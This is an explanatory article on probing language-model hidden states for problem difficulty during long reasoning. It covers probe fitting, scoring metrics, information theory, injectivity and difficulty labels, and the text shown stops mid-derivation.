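# Is problem difficulty lost from a model's hidden states during long reasoning, or only harder to read?

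## How difficulty is read from a model's hidden states

Large language models often work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. Models trained to do this can write thousands of words, usually more for harder problems. Inside the model, each word of the problem and of this text has long lists of numbers attached to it. Several research groups have found that a very simple formula applied to those numbers gives a fair estimate of the problem's difficulty before the model has written anything. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used such estimates to choose which of five models should get each problem, and matched the strongest model's accuracy on a set of competition problems at about 70% lower cost. It is less clear what happens to this information while the model reasons. Studying that requires knowing where the numbers come from and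 how researchers fit and score the formulas.

### Hidden states and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at each position by adding to it. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position.

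Long reasoning produces a great many hidden states. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model used in several of these studies, has 28 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state of 3,584 numbers for every token. A problem of 100 tokens followed by 10,000 tokens of reasoning produces about 283,000 hidden states, which contain about a billion numbers. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) saved the states of eleven models for *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They kept only five layers and every tenth token, and the archive still came to about 3 terabytes.

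What a layer adds comes from two parts. One is a small neural network that works on each position separately. The other is attention, which moves information between positions. For position $i$ the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

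Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Positions whose keys match the query get most of the weight. The result passes through one more linear map and is added to the hidden state at $i$. A layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head.

The sum stops at $i$, so the state at a position can't depend on later text. Most difficulty studies read the state at or near the last token of the prompt because earlier states can't reflect the entire problem.

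A model generates each token by converting the top layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picking one. It then appends that token and runs the layers again for the new position. It repeats this perhaps ten thousand times to produce a reasoning trace before the answer begins. Earlier hidden states never change during this process, so the state at the end of the prompt is the same after 10,000 generated tokens as after one, and in a standard transformer the later positions can still attend to it. If information about difficulty fades during reasoning, it fades from the states at later positions.

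### Fitting a probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the hidden state $h$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$$

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. Their $h$ is the state at the last prompt token, and they choose $w$ and $b$ to minimize the average squared gap between the estimate $\hat{y}$ and the difficulty label $y$.

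With 3,584 weights and only a few hundred problems, plain least squares can reproduce almost any set of labels, shuffled ones included. Ridge regression guards against this with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

$$\sum_n (y_n - w^\top h_n - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the probe rely more on patterns that many problems share. Lugoloobi and colleagues try eight values between 0.001 and 10,000 and keep the one that performs best on separate validation problems.

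Logistic regression handles yes-or-no labels, such as whether the model solved the problem. It turns the same weighted sum into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$, and finds the weights that make the observed successes and failures most probable, again with a penalty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applies this method to 444 programming tasks. Each task has the 2,560-number state of a Qwen3-4B model at the last prompt token and a label for whether the model's first program passed its tests. Di Cicco trains on 80% of the tasks, tests on the other 20%, and repeats this over 50 random splits.

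A probe's score means little unless it is tested on problems that were not in its training set. This is easy to get wrong with reasoning traces, because one problem may have several traces, each with thousands of positions, and the hidden states at all of those positions carry the same difficulty label. If some of these states are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can score well by linking a detail of the problem, such as an unusual number, to its label. All the states from a problem therefore have to go in the same set. Di Cicco keeps a single sample per task. Gjølbye and colleagues average the states over repeated runs, so that each problem supplies one row of data. They then use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the problems into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been the test set.

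How much the grouping matters depends on the label. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probes a model for how it continues after a change to its reasoning, and an ungrouped split altered those results by at most two percentage points. That label can differ between continuations of the same question, whereas a difficulty label is the same for all of them. A probe for difficulty would therefore score perfectly on an ungrouped split just by recognizing the question, so the two-point figure is weak evidence that such a split is safe for difficulty. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which the test set is always an entire planning task with all its items, so a probe gains nothing from distinguishing one task from another.

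A smaller leak comes from the choice of layer. If 28 layers are tried on the test problems and only the best result is reported, that result can look good partly by chance. Di Cicco avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training portion of each split.

### Three ways to score a probe

Suppose a probe estimates the difficulty of five held-out problems, and the model then attempts them.

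| Problem | True difficulty | Probe's estimate | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | yes |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | yes |
| D | 4 | 3.0 | no |
| E | 5 | 4.5 | no |

Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores the sizes of the numbers. The probe has swapped A with B and C with D, so four problems are off by one rank and the fifth is in the right place. The formula is $1 - 6\sum \delta^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $\delta$ is a problem's difference in rank and $n$ is the number of problems. The correlation here is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores -1, and an unrelated one scores about 0.

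R² is calculated from the numbers themselves. The probe's squared errors add up to 2.75. Guessing the average difficulty, 3, for every problem would give a total of 10. R² is therefore $1 - 2.75/10$, or about 0.73, which is the share of the variance in difficulty that the probe accounts for.

AUROC suits yes-or-no outcomes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) expresses it as the probability that a score correctly orders a pair of one success and one failure, with ties counting half. The table has six such pairs. The probe rates the failed problem as harder in five of them and gets only C and D the wrong way round, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5.

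Adding 3 to every estimate in the table would leave the Spearman correlation and AUROC unchanged but lower R² to about -2.9, far worse than guessing the average. This matters whenever a probe fitted at one position is applied to states from another, since a uniform shift in the states would produce this kind of error.

Each of these scores also needs a baseline, because some of what a probe detects is visible in the text of the problem. Di Cicco's probe reaches an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco subtracts the part of each hidden-state entry that prompt length linearly predicts, the probe still reaches 0.842. Gjølbye and colleagues used their ridge probe to predict difficulty scores from five surface features of the prompt, such as its word count and the quantity of numbers in it, and got an R² of about 0.04 on programming problems and 0.08 on mathematics.

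### Difficulty before the first generated token

In the widest survey, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear probes to 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their problems come from Easy2Hard-Bench, which gives each problem a numerical difficulty. For its competition mathematics problems, drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), that number reflects how human contestants did. They sampled 500 problems and read the hidden states at the formatting tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, and scored each probe by Spearman correlation under five-fold cross-validation.

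On the AMC problems, the best probe scored 0.88, using a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B at the last position. Scores varied little between models. The lowest AMC score in the full list is 0.82, from a coding model with half a billion parameters. The fitted trend implies that a tenfold larger model closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, the best score was 0.81, and scores varied much more, with some small models near 0.52. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the best score was 0.58, but there the difficulty labels come from language models' results instead of people's.

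These are the best scores over many layers and positions, picked on the same folds that produced them, so they could be inflated. The inflation seems slight at most. Lugoloobi and colleagues later trained on 640 AMC problems, chose their settings on another 160, and tested once on 2,975 more. They scored 0.83 to 0.87 on human difficulty. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models that both studies cover, the new scores (0.85 and 0.87) are a little higher than the earlier ones.

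The later study also tested baselines that use only the prompt's text. A ridge regression on the prompt's words, weighted towards the distinctive ones (a method called TF-IDF), reached 0.72 to 0.74. Word count alone reached 0.15. The hidden states add some information, but a good part of the ranking could be predicted from vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues found a similar result with different data. They used DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems annotated by difficulty, and read the final layer at the last prompt token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Spearman correlations were 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for a version of Qwen distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token, the correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29.

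This fall is steep but easy to overinterpret. Topic is part of what makes a problem hard, so controlling for it removes some real variation in difficulty along with the shortcut. The fall does show that 0.85 shouldn't be treated as a measure of how finely the states separate an easy geometry problem from a hard one.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues applied the DeepMath probes, without retraining, to 500 problems from MATH, another competition set with five difficulty levels. The average estimate rose with every level in all three models, but the correlations were lower than on DeepMath, at 0.47 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.25 for the distilled model. MATH's coarser labels may explain some of the drop. The distilled model transferred worst even though it held up best under the controls, and no single explanation obviously accounts for both results.

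In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the number of tokens one reasoning model spends on a problem. Using 497 olympiad-level problems, they averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. In each of four models, the combined probes predicted the token count with a Spearman correlation of 0.77 to 0.79. The four sets of estimates agreed closely with one another (0.93 or higher), which suggests that they reflect the problem more than the particular model. Surface features explained about half the variance in the estimates. The signal was spread over many directions in the hidden state, so describing it as a single "difficulty direction" is a simplification.

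A model's success can also be partly predicted at this stage. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether the model's worked solution would be correct. Half the solutions in their data were correct, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The probe was between 60% and 76.4% accurate across six pairings of model and dataset, and in all six it beat BERT, a text classifier given only the words.

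However, the readout can weaken as the reasoning grows longer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that, in general, a linear probe can fail because the states don't hold the information or because they hold it in a form the probe can't read.

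## What "lost" can mean

A readout can weaken even if the hidden states lose no information. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict success for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, and AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.64 at the high one. These probes read states from before the first generated token, so the drop can't come from information fading during reasoning. A more likely explanation is that the labels changed, because the model fails on a different set of problems when it reasons more. The Spearman correlation between the probes' estimates and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

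Loss during reasoning is a separate matter, which concerns a hidden state thousands of tokens into the trace and a difficulty label that stays the same throughout.

### Five alternatives

Suppose a linear probe ranks problems by difficulty well at the end of the prompt and badly 5,000 tokens later. At least five things could have happened. In the toy examples below, difficulty $y$ is $+1$ for hard problems and $-1$ for easy ones, equally often. The variable $a$ is a coin toss between $+1$ and $-1$, and $b = ay$. The noise terms $r$ and $r'$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and are independent of difficulty.

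| What happened to difficulty | The late state | What would still recover it |
|---|---|---|
| It is absent | $(r, r')$ | Nothing |
| It is present but non-linear | $(a, b)$, with $ab = y$ | A probe that can multiply entries |
| It is linear, but its direction has moved | $(r, y)$, where the prompt's state was $(y, r)$ | A linear probe refitted at the late position |
| It is linear but faint | $(0.1y + r,\; r')$ | A linear probe, weakly, given enough problems |
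| It is spread over positions | $(a, r)$ at one position, $(b, r')$ at another | A probe that reads both positions |

The non-linear row is the standard example of a linear probe failing completely on information that is all there. The four possible states are equally common. Problems are hard when the two entries match and easy when they differ. A linear probe estimates $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and its average squared error is

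$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ab - w_1 a - w_2 b - c)^2\big] = 1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + c^2$$

because all the cross terms average to zero. Any weight other than zero makes the error larger. The best linear probe therefore answers 0 for every problem and has an R² of 0, and more training problems won't help it. A probe that also receives the product $ab$ puts a weight of 1 on it and has an R² of 1. A small neural network can learn the product too, though checking what such a probe has learned takes extra controls.

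A reasoning model could have a code like this if the sign of its difficulty direction depended on what it was doing, for example positive while calculating and negative while checking. A single linear probe fitted to both phases would fail, but a separate linear probe for each phase would succeed, which would look like evidence that the direction had moved. So whether the code appears "non-linear" or "moved" depends partly on which states a researcher puts into the same probe.

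Something similar happened with a small GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Its representation of the board looked non-linear when researchers probed for black and white discs, but linear when Neel Nanda and colleagues probed for the current player's discs and the opponent's. Color is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable in non-linear form and computing with it, although small recurrent networks do this when trained to repeat sequences. That makes a non-linear code for difficulty less likely before any direct test, but it isn't strong evidence, because researchers mostly use linear tools, which tend to find linear codes.

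Difficulty may still be encoded in the hidden states but along a different direction, which is the easiest alternative to loss to test. In the toy example, the old probe's output is pure noise, but a refitted probe recovers difficulty perfectly. So if a probe trained on the prompt fails at a late position, that is only weak evidence that difficulty has been lost.

Faint information is harder to rule out. In the table's example, the correlation between the first entry and difficulty is about 0.1. With 100 test problems, correlations of that size often arise by chance. Ridge regression can also understate faint information. Suppose an entry of the state is exactly $0.01y$. Recovering $y$ takes a weight of 100, but the ridge penalty grows with the square of the weight. With 500 problems and $\alpha = 1$, the fitted weight is only about 5 and R² is about 0.09, although the entry determines difficulty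 perfectly. The predictions would still rank the problems perfectly, which is one reason to report Spearman correlation alongside R².

When difficulty is spread over positions, as in the last row, no probe of any kind can recover it from a single position, because $a$ alone is random. In a milder case, each of many positions carries a weak signal of difficulty, and pooling across positions can make that signal detectable.

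Published results usually leave several alternatives open. Gjølbye and colleagues refitted linear probes at many layers and positions in generated solutions, after removing whatever trace length could predict. For programming problems, the best R² in each reasoning model ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. Refitting accounts for a change in the direction that encodes difficulty. But the variance these probes missed could still be absent from the hidden states, or present in a form that is non-linear, faint or spread out. Gjølbye and colleagues note that they did not test for non-linear representations.

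### What the model keeps and what one position can lose

Even if a hidden state late in the reasoning no longer encodes the problem's difficulty, the model can still use the problem itself. The prompt's hidden states stay fixed during generation, so the model computes their keys and values once, stores them, and reuses them for every new token. The exception is when the software discards old keys and values to save memory.

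Only the state at the current position can lack the difficulty information, and that state may recover the information at the next layer or the next token by attending to the prompt. The state also has little need to hold everything. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) notes that these models have a stored representation of every input token at each step and usually need only a few of them to predict the next token.

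*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's direct influence on the current state fades. A model received two different prompts followed by the same text, so any difference between its states had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the distance from the prompt and $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size when the distance grows tenfold. The variation caused by different continuations stayed about the same size. We would see this pattern if information about the prompt were growing faint. Xiang also proved that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink about as fast as $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors, but the bound is too loose to constrain trained models at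 the lengths measured.

These models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the distances stopped at about 2,000 tokens. More importantly, the shared text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to the prompts. A reasoning trace, by contrast, repeats its problem's numbers and may contain false starts that are more common on hard problems. Xiang calls information in the generated text "exterior" and information held only in the network's state "interior", and found that the prompt's language remained decodable from freely generated text. A late probe for difficulty could likewise succeed by detecting signs of difficulty in the trace, even if the prompt's direct influence had become negligible.

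### Mutual information

The strictest meaning of "lost" comes from information theory. Let $Y$ be the difficulty label and $Z$ the hidden state. The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

The mutual information between the state and the label is zero only if the two are independent. In the toy examples, hard and easy are equally common, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The pair $(a, b)$ has 1 bit of mutual information with difficulty, although each entry by itself has none. The faint state has about 0.007 bits.

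The data processing inequality states that no calculation on $Z$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. For any function $f$,

$$I(Y; f(Z)) \le I(Y; Z)$$

A late hidden state is a function of the text so far, so it can't contain more information about difficulty than that text does. The trace adds no information about human difficulty to the prompt, because the model generates it from the prompt by random sampling, which doesn't involve the test-takers. But the trace can add information about whether the model will succeed on this particular attempt, because the random choices made along the way affect the outcome.

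The two sides of the inequality are equal when $f$ is reversible. If every text led to a different hidden state, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the state, so the state would have lost no information.

### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models have this property with probability 1 over their random starting weights. In such a model, any two different texts that fit in the context window produce different final-layer states at their last tokens. This holds for a prompt followed by 10,000 tokens of reasoning as well as for a short prompt.

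The proof treats the squared distance between the last states of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. Attention, normalization and the usual smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes them exactly, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two texts, for instance by making one attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states coincide. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so this holds for every pair at once. Nikolaou and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can't concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights onto a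 set with no volume, so training preserves the property.

If two problems never produce the same late state, the late state identifies the problem and therefore its human difficulty. That would rule out "absent" as a meaning of "lost". Nikolaou and colleagues draw this conclusion, writing that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

Their experiments support the theorem. They compared last-token states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a match was one millionth. They also recovered prompts exactly, but they used the hidden states at every position. Their algorithm finds one token at a time by comparing candidates with the state at that position, so each state only has to identify one more token after a known beginning. They left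 recovery from the last state alone to future work, so they have not shown that a problem can be read back from one state thousands of tokens later. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more demanding standard, essentially counting a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

### Finite precision

The theorem treats weights and states as real numbers with unlimited digits. Actual hardware rounds them. A state of 3,584 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most

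$$3{,}584 \times 16 = 57{,}344 \text{ bits}$$

An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 152,000 takes $\log_2 152{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits to specify, so an arbitrary sequence of 10,000 tokens takes about 172,000 bits. There are far more such sequences than possible states, so many sequences must share a state. This sharing becomes unavoidable at about 3,300 tokens.

Other papers have made the same kind of count. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) divide the space of possible vectors into cells of width $\varepsilon$, where the model can't distinguish between inputs in the same cell. This gives at most $(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)^{dm}$ distinguishable inputs for $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers within a radius $r$. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each could hold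 about 1,931 arbitrary tokens.

This means the theorem can't be literally true of all long texts on real hardware, but it doesn't show that a state has to lose difficulty. Almost all possible token sequences are gibberish, and real traces are much more predictable. If each token added 1 bit on average, given the text before it, a 10,000-token trace would fit in 10,000 bits. A trace that long would exceed the state's capacity only if it averaged more than 5.7 bits per token. A 100-token problem takes at most about 1,720 bits, and a label with five difficulty levels takes at most 2.3, so a state could discard nearly everything about the trace and still have room for the label.

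However, a vector can hold enough information to regenerate a text without holding it in a form the model can use well. The cramming experiments optimized an input vector until a model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from it almost perfectly, but *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that the model did worse on other tasks when it worked from such vectors.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that some different sequences produce states that get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. For example, this happens with a string of ones and the same string with one more added, assuming that the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states was near the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because a distance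 can be above zero and still too small for the hardware to register. But a long run of ones is an extreme case. Varied digits delayed the effect, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no exact collisions among samples from 100,000 ordinary texts, using models with up to 8 billion parameters and 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits also caused none, but rounding to 4 bits caused a few in the deepest layers. As texts got longer, the hardest-to-separate pairs moved closer together per changed token. The length comparison stopped at 512 tokens, so applying it to a 10,000-token trace is a long extrapolation.

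Rounding seems unlikely to erase difficulty completely. But this is little reassurance, because two states count as different even if they differ only in the last digit of a single entry. A lookup table could use that digit to return the difficulty of every problem it had stored, but it would be useless for a new one.

### Usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had worked through the consequences of this five years before the injectivity theorem. They proposed that probing should mean estimating mutual information. A probe assigns a probability $q(y \mid z)$ to each label, and its average surprise at the true label, $H_q(Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(y \mid z)]$, can't be lower than the real uncertainty $H(Y \mid Z)$. Therefore

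$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid Z)$$

The gap is the probe's error. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every state is unique, setting floating-point precision aside. The data processing inequality then implies that the states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something only about language, not about the model. For difficulty, it would measure how well a problem's text determines its difficulty. Its score would be the same at every position in the trace, so it couldn't detect a change in the readout. They concluded that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information, and left others to define that.

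Their own measurements show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT, whose vectors depend on context, with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's. But because training data was limited, the probes for parts of speech in Basque left more uncertainty with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.29 bits).

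Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition that takes such limits seriously. It starts with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, each of which may also ignore its input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

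Usable information is how much access to the state reduces that uncertainty, where $\varnothing$ means no input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but almost no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt them. In the toy example, the state $(a, b)$ has no usable information for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that can multiply.

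The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and so does a layer that computes $ab$ and writes it into the state. The linear readout of difficulty can therefore rise or fall along a trace while mutual information stays constant. For linear predictors with a fixed spread around their estimates, usable information equals R² times the variance of the label, up to a constant factor that depends on the spread, so a fall in a linear probe's R² is a fall in usable information for that family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which is the information a family of predictors can use beyond what some other variable provides. Comparing a difficulty probe with a baseline such as prompt length is an informal way to estimate it.

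The family of allowed readouts has to be limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if there is no restriction on how the network might encode information. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. The paper is about matching a network's computations, which is a stronger demand than predicting a label. Its results suggest that we would learn very little about the model if an unrestricted readout succeeded.

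### What failed probes can support

A probe's score gives a lower limit on how much information a state contains. If the probe fails, that limit is near zero, so the state could still contain any amount of information.

Trying more kinds of probe doesn't solve this, because any finite set of probes will miss some way of encoding difficulty. Suppose difficulty is the product of 20 independent features, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Any 19 of them carry no information about difficulty, so a probe that combines at most 19 features at a time does no better than chance. This includes the probe that solved the two-feature case by multiplying pairs. It would be odd for a model to store difficulty this way, but that is an argument about plausibility, which failed probes can't establish.

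Even within one family of predictors, finite data limits what a failure can show. Xu and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the error in estimating usable information with linear predictors. If inputs, labels and weights all have length at most 1, then with 500 problems and 90% confidence, the bound is about 1.4, which is larger than the usable information itself could be. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 100,000 problems. Real errors are normally much smaller, but the bound is too loose for studies with a few hundred problems, so they have to rely on held-out scores and confidence intervals.

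Researchers can report an upper bound on a probe's performance instead of calling difficulty "absent". Suppose they train a linear probe on 2,000 competition problems, using hidden states from one layer of one model, 5,000 tokens into the trace. On 500 new problems, the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.02 with human difficulty, with a 95% interval from about -0.07 to 0.11. They can then report that this probe's correlation at that layer and position is probably no higher than 0.11, and give the same method's score at the end of the prompt for comparison.

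That interval applies only to the probe that was trained. Usable information is defined by the best linear probe, which might do better. A claim about all linear probes needs evidence that the training method finds signals when they are present. One way to test this is to add an artificial difficulty signal of known strength to the same late states and train again. If the method reliably recovers a signal that would give a correlation of 0.2 but misses one at 0.1, then a linear signal of 0.2 or more is unlikely to be present at that position, but one of 0.1 could easily be.

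## Choosing a difficulty label and finding its ceiling

A probe can also fail because of its label. If much of the variation in a label is random, no hidden state can predict that part. A label can also measure something the model no longer needs, in which case the probe's accuracy may fall even though the model is working normally.

Published studies use "difficulty" for at least four quantities: how hard people find a problem, how often a model fails it, how long a model reasons about it, and how much work remains partway through a solution.

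### Human difficulty

Human difficulty usually comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models for educational tests. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each person $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. The probability that the person solves the problem is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

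The percentage of people who solve a problem is a cruder measure, because different people take different tests. Suppose half the contestants solve a problem in a younger students' contest, and half solve a different problem in an older students' contest, where average ability is 1 higher on the Rasch scale. The percentages are equal, but the Rasch model estimates that the older students' problem is about 1 harder, provided that some people or problems appear in both contests.

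The AMC labels come from fits of this kind to secondary-school students' results. They stay the same whatever model, setting or position a researcher studies, so a change in the label can't explain a drop in a probe's score between the prompt and the 5,000th token of the trace. This makes human difficulty the best default label for studying whether hidden states lose information about difficulty.

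Item response theory also works when the test-takers are models. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted the Rasch formula to repeated runs of 32 language models, using the number of successes on each problem. The resulting difficulties had Spearman correlations of only 0.55 with Codeforces ratings and 0.42 with MATH's difficulty levels. A probe that reproduced the MATH levels perfectly would score 0.42 against the model-based label. The R² values of 0.22 to 0.37 that Gjølbye and colleagues report during generation are also for this pooled model difficulty, so they don't directly measure how well the states encode human difficulty.

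Difficulty rankings for people and models can differ for mundane reasons. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared the two rankings on short film reviews. One review that mentioned Anthony Hopkins was among the easiest for people, who know how good an actor he is. It was very hard for neural networks because the text had few positive or negative words.

### Success over repeated runs

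For one model under fixed settings, model difficulty is easy to define by the model's success rate on a problem. This rate is estimated as $k/K$, where $k$ is the number of successes in $K$ runs. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on this label for their AMC problems. The probes scored 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models, well below the 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

Noise in the success rates could explain some of that gap. Lugoloobi and Russell suggested noise as one explanation for their low scores on GSM8K, where the labels come from other models' results. They also proposed that models encode what people find hard better than what other language models find hard. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the human-difficulty probe improved and the probe for the GSM8K labels got worse. Those labels didn't change during training,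 so noise in them can't explain the decline by itself. The model may have become less like the models whose results produced the labels.

### Reasoning length

Measuring reasoning length requires no answer key and only one or two runs per problem. Ishraq and colleagues used as their difficulty label the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B generated, averaged over two runs. They stopped each run at 32,768 tokens. Of their 497 problems, 194 reached this cap in at least one run and 141 reached it in both, so those 141 all have the same label.

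The ties lower the best possible overall score only slightly, since a perfect ranking would still have a Spearman correlation of about 0.99 with the capped label. But they remove all differences in the label among the problems that took longest, which matters if a study is mainly about long reasoning.

Length is also an ambiguous measure of how hard a problem is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A probe for length may therefore be closer to a probe for human difficulty than to one for failure.

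The model's uncertainty about its next token would be a worse substitute. In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this uncertainty was high on easy problems, lower on medium ones and high again on hard ones, so a label based on it would group the easiest problems with the hardest.

### Difficulty that remains

All of these labels describe the whole problem, but partway through a solution, the model may instead need information about the work that remains. Suppose it spends 6,000 tokens finding a substitution that turns a hard integral into a routine one. The remaining work is then much the same as for a problem that began with the routine integral, so distinguishing the two problems in its current state would do little to help the model finish.

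*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates this changing difficulty from hidden states. It treats each paragraph break in the trace as the end of a step. If the break is at token $t_s$ and the reasoning ends at token $t_{\text{end}}$, the remaining length is $r_s = t_{\text{end}} - t_s$. DyCon rescales $\ln(1+r_s)$ to run from 0 to 1 and trains a ridge probe to predict the result from the hidden state at the break, using traces for 600 problems from MATH.

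The best probes had an R² of 0.64 to 0.80 across four models. Without the logarithm, R² fell to between 0.50 and 0.62, because a few very long traces dominated the fit.

The probe's estimate is useful for deciding when to stop reasoning. During generation, DyCon uses it to adjust the model's next-token scores. When little difficulty seems to remain, DyCon lowers the scores of words such as "wait" that tend to start another round of checking. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this shortened traces on 500 MATH problems by 19% and left accuracy at 92%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 contest, the model solved 16 with DyCon and 10 when a constant replaced the changing estimate.

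However, predicting remaining length doesn't require much information about the original problem. At a fraction $u$ of the way through a trace of $L$ tokens, the remaining length is $L(1-u)$, and

$$\ln\big(L(1-u)\big) = \ln L + \ln(1-u)$$

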